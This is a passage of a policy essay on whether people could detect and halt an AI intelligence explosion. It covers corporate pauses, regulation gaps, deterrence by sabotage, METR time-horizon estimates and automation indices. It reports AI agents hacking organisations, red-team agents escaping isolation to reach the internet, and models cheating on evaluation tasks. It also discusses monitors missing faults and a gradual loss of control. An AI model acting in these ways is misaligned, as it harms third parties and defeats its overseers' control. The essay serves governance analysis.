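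- Anthropic, November. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted this and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

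So companies can and do stop some of their own work. The five links did not all hold up equally well.

### How quickly anyone noticed

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a likely reason. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. It has since extended its monitoring, adding automated systems that check a model's internal activity at every token and investigate anything suspicious.

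Like OpenAI, other companies learned late what their systems had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Anthropic went back through 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. An AI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

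Delays like these would matter far more in an intelligence explosion, because more progress would happen during each one. OpenAI took seven days from the end of the Hugging Face attack to attribute it to its agents. At ten times today's pace, the speed in Chan and colleagues' projection, seven days would bring as much progress as 70 days do now.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Progress let through at ten times today's pace |
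|---|---|---|
| From the end of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's attribution | 7 days | 70 days |
| From OpenAI's restart on 1 October to its announcement on 23 October | 22 days | About 7 months |
| From the opening of the Medicare files to the Australian government hearing of it | 84 days | About 2.3 years |
| From Google's break-ins in May to its disclosure | At least 110 days | At least 3 years |

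The first row measures how long a developer took to understand what its own agents had done, while the other three measure how long outsiders waited to hear. A company can halt its research without telling anyone, so those longer delays matter most when a government must decide whether to stop the research, or when a rival's decision depends on knowing what the first company is doing.

The table assumes a steady tenfold pace. If research were still accelerating, more would get through. People might also need to notice the acceleration itself more than the agents' behaviour, and it could look like a run of good results, with no victim to report it.

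By the same arithmetic, if research ran at ten times today's pace, an 11-day halt to all of it would hold back as much progress as is now made in 110 days. A company would then have more reason to pause, because each day would delay so much progress, but also more reason to continue, because it would lose so much of its lead each day.

### Who gave the orders, and what they covered

In each of these cases, the company itself decided to stop. That makes the second link look strong, because nobody had to argue about jurisdiction or wait for a court. But it also means that the only people known to have used such authority had a commercial interest in continuing. OpenAI said the September halt, which lasted 11 days, had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Nobody has seen what the company would do if a halt needed to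 last a year.

People also had the means to stop it. When OpenAI ordered its training to stop, the training stopped, and none of the accounts describes an agent resisting. The orders covered different amounts of the work, however, so how much they achieved is a separate question.

Anthropic's delay is the longest of the autumn pauses but may achieve the least. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because researchers and their AI systems can keep improving algorithms, data and existing models during the delay, then begin the postponed training run with better methods.

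OpenAI's September halt was much shorter but covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It therefore probably held back more research per day, although nobody seems to have estimated how much. A pause is weaker evidence that people can stop an intelligence explosion if much of the research continued during it.

OpenAI's preparations for restarting were less reassuring about whether people could stop an AI. It had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is some comfort, but it doesn't rule out routes that take more skill to exploit.

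### Rivals and the length of a halt

The two autumn pauses did not overlap, since OpenAI resumed on 1 October and Anthropic's delay began in November. A company can also benefit from a rival's caution without doing anything wrong, just by keeping to its own schedule.

Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if it halted all its work for six weeks. The fourth link therefore depends heavily on how long the stop must last. Amodei thinks the risks can become "very small" if developers make the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. A leading company or country might manage a stop of a few months alone, but a stop of several years would need international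 agreement or some way of forcing rivals to comply.

Whether a stop holds is the hardest link for outsiders to judge. OpenAI ended its September halt when it judged its own safeguards good enough, and the public announcement came three weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV's report doesn't say when the vulnerabilities were found or how serious they were, but they show that OpenAI's own checks had not found everything.

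Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company decides when it is satisfied. It also kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The engineer does believe that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. This is weak verification, but it relies on an existing law with penalties. Outside evaluators may provide better verification. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR has been evaluating Anthropic's models and safety practices since October.

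### Whether companies and governments want to stop

The pauses show some willingness, and so does a change in company leaders' public statements. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, had been warning that self-improving systems could soon escape human control. In November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control.

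None of this is a plan to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

That promise depends on the company recognising that it has been wrong, and it leaves the judgement to people who have staked their careers and a newly listed company on the opposite view. Lifland wants to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as the race allowed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that rivals may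 copy Anthropic's good practices, but he thinks those practices are still woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself.

Anthropic's own record is also a reason for caution about company promises. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is a fairly candid admission that the company is worried about the fourth link. But during an explosion, a company is most likely to be tempted to take risks when a competitor is close behind, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that case.

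The later delays count in Anthropic's favour, since the new policy did not prevent them, but they don't restore the old pledge. Amodei presents the delay and the company's other voluntary measures as experiments, which the company can end whenever it likes.

The American government is less favourable to a stop. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps like those he had proposed, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Around the same time, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that the president had no intention of slowing AI down. So the companies that asked for restraint that autumn were asking a government that didn't want to impose it. A future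 president might take another view, or this one might change his mind after a disaster, but the change would have to come before the damage was irreversible.

### Proposals that would bind rivals

A company that stops alone bears the full burden of stopping but removes only its own share of the danger. Several proposals try to solve this by making everyone slow down together.

The most direct proposal is the limit on capability growth that Chan and colleagues suggest. Amodei wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule for itself.

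These waits sound like the approval delays in the worked example of ten rounds, where a 90-day delay in every round prevented any acceleration at all. They are weaker in practice. In the example, all work stopped during the wait. Under a waiting period, the company can carry on with its older models, so each new model joins the research late but the research itself never stops. Lifland's group estimates the results for two milestones:

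| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland still thinks a waiting period is worth having, because even the short version gives companies practice at slowing down, though he would make it longer.

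Limits on capability also need an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points to the main objection, which is that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits both problems. A company could stay under the limit while its systems became much better at research. The plan also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

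Amodei wants laws to cover these jobs. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. Lifland supports giving regulators this power but expects bitter disputes over its use, since nobody yet has a reliable way to assess the risk. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. One advantage of a cap is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence.

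Being able to pause particular research workloads, which Chan and colleagues also want, would strengthen the third link, because an official could halt automated research without cutting off the hospitals and banks that use the same data centre. The main objection is that this power could be abused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. Such a pause could also be hard to apply, because code that trains a successor may look much like code that serves a customer, and a company that wanted to hide the training would have AI systems to help it.

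Any agreement among rivals needs verification, or each will suspect the others of cheating. Chan and colleagues propose audits and permanent outside supervisors inside companies, and compare the supervisors to the inspectors the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. A law could require companies within one country to admit supervisors. Verification between countries conflicts with secrecy, because the inspections that would reassure a rival could also show it how to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues add that verification methods must change as AI does, so an agreement that inspectors could check when governments signed it might be impossible to check a year later. The incident hotline between the United States and China that Amodei mentions is a useful beginning, but it only passes on news of accidents and doesn't let either country confirm that the other has stopped.

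### Stopping a rival by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will restrain one another by threat, as they do with nuclear weapons, and don't expect voluntary pauses by companies to end the race between states. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs or physically attack its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether or not the state could control the AI it built.

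If this works, it supplies the fourth link without requiring trust. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let others see enough of what happens inside the centres, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

The main objection is that deterrence needs a threshold that rivals can see being crossed, and a software explosion may not cross one. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a laboratory could speed up its research tenfold on chips it already owns without building anything, and its rivals would have to decide from spies' reports whether to risk a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting the thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no clean technical solution.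 A state might attack an ordinary research programme if it set the threshold too low, or find that the explosion was already over if it waited for certainty.

States do not consistently carry out preventive sabotage of this kind. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Deterrence may still work if leaders fear an attack, but the example shows that a state can see a dangerous project coming, have the means to disrupt it, and decide that doing so would be worse than letting it continue.

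Sabotage could also fail against the AI systems themselves. It wouldn't affect copies that had already left the data centre, and a threat that might make a government back down wouldn't necessarily work on an AI.

### What stopping today's systems proves about later ones

The events of 2026 are good evidence that a company can pause its own training for some weeks. They also count against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI stopped twice while its rivals carried on. Of the five links, authority and means were the strongest, at least inside a single company. Noticing was slow, and rivals did not stop together. The halts lasted only until the companies that ordered them were satisfied.

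A much more capable system would test the same links in new ways. The agents in OpenAI's security exercise found flaws that its engineers had missed, and OpenAI could repair them because the agents were working for it. Agents that found such flaws for their own purposes would have no reason to report them. OpenAI is confident that its monitors would catch most escapes now, but that confidence depends on the current gap between what its systems can do and what its monitors can detect.

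The people responsible for stopping AI systems will also depend more on AI. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. An order to halt could then pass through systems much like the ones it is meant to halt. Such an off switch would be less secure than a circuit breaker operated by a person, because it would work only if some AI systems cooperated.

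The year's events also give some reason for hope. OpenAI had much better monitoring in October than in July, largely because the July attack exposed the gaps, and companies that have practised stopping should be quicker the next time. If capabilities rise gradually, with failures that are alarming but survivable, the chain could grow stronger as the danger grows. Much depends on whether warnings keep coming early enough. The victim of the July attack noticed the intrusion within days, and the agents had not settled anywhere out of OpenAI's reach.

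The two-condition argument runs into trouble when it generalizes from one company to all developers. OpenAI's ability to stop its own research is little evidence that people could prevent an explosion at a laboratory that declines to stop. As of early December 2026, nobody has shown that they could halt all the leading developers at once, and human control can be relied on to prevent an explosion only if it extends to the least cautious of them.

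## Judging whether a threshold could be crossed unrecognised

People took days or months to work out what had happened in the break-ins of 2026. Whether anyone would recognise the start of an intelligence explosion depends partly on what they are watching for, because "it has started" could refer to at least three thresholds:

- AI research becomes self-accelerating. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, without extra people or chips.
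- AI research becomes fully automated, so that people no longer do any of the work.
- People lose the power to stop the research.

A company could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, for instance if research began to accelerate itself while people still did much of the work.

| Threshold | Who could see it first | When | Data they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration | Research managers inside the company | Probably months later, as a change in the trend | The pace of progress, and spending on people, experiments and AI labour |
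| Full automation | The company's research staff | At about the time it happens | Records of who proposed, ran and judged the research |
| Loss of the power to stop | Whoever orders a halt that fails | Possibly not until they try | Shutdown drills, and a reliable list of where the systems are running |

Self-acceleration is probably the hardest to see as it happens. In the tenfold projection by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, then doubles again in about 3.4. After eight months, software is four times as efficient as at the start, compared with 3.4 times at a steady pace. An observer would have to measure efficiency to well within 20 per cent to tell the two apart, and present estimates are much rougher. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the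 ability. After about a year the difference is clear, because efficiency has risen 16-fold instead of 7-fold, but by then progress is already three times as fast as at the start.

Full automation should be easier to recognise from the inside, since the staff would have no work left to do, but it is difficult to foresee. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They divide research tasks into four levels, from engineering at the lowest to running experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that there may be little data on those levels until shortly before full automation. People may also disagree about whether full automation has happened. For example, if a director approves research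 plans that she can't follow, her approval is still recorded as a human contribution.

The third threshold may be crossed without anyone noticing, because nobody would find out that a halt no longer worked until somebody ordered one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's description of how control could gradually be lost during full recursive self-improvement, with rare faults in the systems' aims "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

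### What a growth curve can't settle

Ord shows that even perfect measurements of a finite stretch of progress can't establish whether it will lead to singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite by a finite date. In his continuous model, each level of capability takes a certain time to pass through, and growth is singular only if these times add up to a finite total as capability rises without limit. A laboratory can measure only the levels it has already passed, and those took a finite time whether or not the total is finite.

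Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under economic models of AI research, this might look like the start of singular growth. But if the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but still finite on every date. Research with poor returns today could also enter a more productive period later. Ord therefore treats returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited evidence against one. He adds that outcomes near the borderline depend on tiny differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

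His result is less of a problem for the ordinary definition of an explosion, in which years of progress happen in months. People can see that the last six months brought more progress than the previous three years without knowing anything about infinity. But they have to choose a scale for measuring progress, and the answer can depend on which one they choose. Suppose a model's score rose from 100 to 200 last year and reaches 400 ten months later. That is two years' progress in ten months if a year's progress means 100 points, but only one year's progress, and so a slight acceleration, if it means a doubling.

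Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of points each year on the Elo scale, which rates players' strength. But each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by roughly ten, so gaining 100 points a year multiplies those odds by about 1.8 every year. The same progress is therefore linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds. Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure for intelligence in general, let alone on which scale.

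Someone who waits for the curve to bend upwards could also miss a dangerous change. Ord points out that AI might make all research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress would then happen every year, with no further acceleration.

Because so much depends on how long each round of improvement takes, Ord suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report these generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be a good addition to the usual figures, because a drop from six months to six weeks per round would be important to explain however intelligence is measured.

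Toner and colleagues found a different obstacle at their workshop, which was that participants with opposing expectations could explain away each other's evidence. Some expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and others expected a plateau below human level in some important areas. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress saw poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected rapid progress saw momentum. Those who expected a plateau replied that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so progress on them only brought AI closer to the next point where it would stall. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult either to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out. Chan and colleagues,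 who want governments to watch for the onset, acknowledge that they leave a precise operational definition to future work.

### Research that outsiders can't see

AI companies hold most of the useful data. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. Even the returns to research effort are hard to estimate without knowing how a company divides its spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

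Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how far the law would help. They compare the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, as these stood in January 2026. They find three gaps:

- Scope. It is often unclear whether a rule covers a system that never leaves the company. The California and New York laws do address internal use, and require companies to assess the risks before using a model "extensively" inside, but neither law defines "extensively".
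- Timing. The rules assume products that change at each release, while a company can retrain an internal system daily and connect it to new tools. Under the European code, the company itself judges whether the changes are material enough to require a new assessment. Many small changes could each look immaterial and still add up to a much more capable system.
- Information. Products on the market attract users, researchers and journalists who report what they can do. An internal system produces no such signals, so regulators mostly learn what the company tells them.

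The last gap can be circular. Under the proposed federal law, officials could demand a company's code and model weights only if they already knew it had a system worth asking about. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run.

California and New York also require companies to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If progress were ten times as fast as today, the three months between summaries would contain what would take two and a half years at today's rate. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most serious incidents would cover five months of such progress, and New York's 72-hour deadline would cover one month. Regulators would receive the companies' summaries but not the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in either law that lets regulators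 check the summaries against the results.

Most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written after the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, thought a company was unlikely to hide its best model. They believed the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a company for showing its lead. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of Forethought warned that this could change once internal systems drive most of the research, since a company might then gain more from keeping a model to itself than from selling it.

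The gap between the best internal model and the best public one is therefore worth watching, and Toner and colleagues include it among their proposed indicators. A longer gap could have innocent causes, such as extra safety testing, and outsiders can't measure it unless the company discloses what it is using internally.

### Whether anything would count as an alarm

People could also have the information and still fail to act on it together. Yudkowsky argues this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Groups of three reported it 38 per cent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 per cent of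 the time. Each student in a group saw the others looking calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks nothing will do the same for human-level AI, because after each advance people will still be able to say it is decades away without looking foolish. Experts may also misjudge how close it is. In 1939 Fermi thought a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, but he produced one in Chicago three years later. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

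The essay is about the arrival of human-level AI, but its argument also applies to an intelligence explosion, which is even harder to define. The examples of Fermi and Wright are weaker support than they look, because Yudkowsky chose them with hindsight and many other experts have predicted breakthroughs too early. The argument about shared alarm doesn't depend on these examples.

The events of 2026 support it only in part. In July, staff at the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the day it appeared, including Amodei. Voicing alarm had clearly become acceptable, at least within the industry.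 But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump, who had the most authority to act on the evidence, dismissed the fears as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### The case that people would notice

One good reason to doubt that a threshold could pass unseen is that change may be gradual. If automating research takes several years, each company's staff, customers and rivals will see many intermediate stages. Toner and colleagues add that skill at AI research may take time to carry over to fields such as manufacturing. People could use that delay to respond if they knew it had begun.

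Scale should also make an explosion easier to notice. Running millions of AI researchers takes data centres, chips and electricity, and a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. This is strong evidence against an unnoticed explosion at a secret site. It is much weaker evidence against an unnoticed software explosion at a known company, which would need no new buildings or chips.

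Employees of AI companies are probably the best safeguard against deliberate secrecy. They sign letters, talk to journalists and sometimes resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Limited legal protection could weaken this safeguard. In the wording that Kwon and Casper examine, California's whistleblower protections cover employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and New York's law has no equivalent. Automation could also weaken the safeguard, because a laboratory that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could speak out.

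A large acceleration ought to show up in at least some indicators, because benchmarks, staff surveys, spending and product releases have different weaknesses. But several of these figures come from the same few companies, so an error or omission by one company could affect all of those figures.

These points make it unlikely that an intelligence explosion at a leading company would go entirely unnoticed for long, but they give less reason to expect agreement about what was happening. Staff might be sure that something had changed while officials, rivals and many experts still attributed the change to bigger computers.

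### Time horizons and a trial of developers

Public benchmarks measure what AI can do, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that they can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, according to METR figures that Chan and colleagues use.

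In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every three months, that difference equals about 14 months of progress.

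The estimates have other sources of error besides cheating. METR's tasks take people at most about 16 hours, and METR regards longer horizons as unreliable, so two of the three estimates extend well past anything it has tested. At the top of the scale, small gains in reliability also produce very large gains in the time horizon, which Ord compares to an engineer's "mean time between failures". Suppose a model has a fixed chance of going wrong in each hour of work. If that chance is 1 per cent, the model gets through 69 hours half the time. At 0.1 per cent it gets through about 693 hours, and at zero its horizon is infinite. As Ord says, the model would then be perfect at the kinds of task in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

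Asking the people who use AI seems a natural alternative. METR tested how far to trust them in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average, listed 246 real tasks that they needed to do. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI tools. The results were:

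| | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24 per cent less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20 per cent less |
| Measured result | 19 per cent more |

The developers thought the AI tools sped them up when the tools actually slowed them down, and they still believed this after doing the work. The trial was small and tested early 2025 tools with people who already knew their code extremely well, so the slowdown is little evidence about AI today, and the developers' misjudgement is the more lasting finding.

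METR ran a larger follow-up from August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent faster, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably higher. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most. A trial like this needs people who are willing to work without AI, so it becomes less reliable as the gain from AI grows.

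### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. On its R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes large pieces of work that AI does under close human direction. None was at AL5, so by this measure Anthropic had not crossed the threshold of full automation in any part of its research.

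A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks, which it sorted into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

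The obvious weakness is that Claude is grading Claude, and the two may share blind spots. The index also sorts work into levels, so if many tasks sat just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of them up to it. And because AL3 means close direction while AL4 means supervision, a task could move up simply because busy researchers had stopped watching closely. The rise might therefore reflect better AI or weaker oversight, and it would take other evidence to tell which.

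The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the tasks that Claude leads had once taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helps with the remaining tasks, or smaller if there are bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

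Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 suspicious-looking transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to staff. This may be a sensible use of staff time, but a serious fault that the automated systems ranked low would probably never reach a person.

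Publishing all this was still better than publishing nothing. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements and to have outside evaluators monitor key ones. If those evaluators could themselves grade a random sample of the tasks, they would remove much of the doubt about Claude's ratings.

### The companies' own thresholds

Companies have also said in advance what would count as a dangerous degree of self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

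Attributing faster progress to AI is difficult because progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. It also has to convert gains in staff productivity into gains in overall progress, and the right conversion is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate. Its guess is that progress would double if AI in effect made every researcher work about five times as fast.

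If the staff's reported fourfold gain is right, the company has to reach about 40-fold by its own conversion, which puts it a tenth of the way to its threshold. By Redwood's conversion it has to reach only about fivefold, which puts it most of the way there. Redwood's author doubts that the fourfold figure measures real acceleration, and METR's trial makes that doubt reasonable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels for self-improvement:

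- "High" means that the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a whole generation of model improvement arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

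People could check the second test for Critical against a calendar, but the result would come late. If "several months" means four, AI would have made about 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI could say that the threshold had been crossed. By Chan and colleagues' definition, an intelligence explosion would arguably be under way before the test was complete. Anthropic's word "sustained" raises the same problem. A company that acts after the first fast month will sometimes be reacting to a fluke, but waiting to be certain uses up time when it is most valuable.

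*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI report measures such as productivity, the use of coding agents and how often people have to intervene, but neither has said what values would trigger limits. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the company would act differently if Claude led 50 or even 80 per cent of its research.

### Fourteen proposed indicators

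*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest set of proposals. It recommends 14 indicators and stresses that none is reliable by itself.

| Kind | Indicators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks; how often oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance | Tests are tidier than real research, and models may recognise them |
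| Surveys | Staff views of their own productivity; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions | People misjudge their own speed |
| Working records | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-produced work with defects; incidents in which AI subverts research | They include only the faults that someone finds |
| Company data | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Slow to change, and often commercially sensitive |

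Several of these indicators measure what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both. It may give people more time and better tools to check work, but it may also produce far more work to check and leave the checkers less familiar with the details. A company that tracked only the hours it spent on review could therefore believe that oversight was improving while the gap grew. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reading indicators together. If AI is involved in more high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects, that should worry people more than either change alone.

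The experiment with a deliberately subversive model is a version of planting known faults in the research. It measures whether oversight would catch sabotage, but not whether a model would attempt it unprompted.

The indicators also differ in how early they appear. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to give early warning, because a model can do a task before a company relies on it. Hiring and spending show what companies actually do, but they change later. In a fast transition, AI might sideline researchers before their employer changed its hiring.

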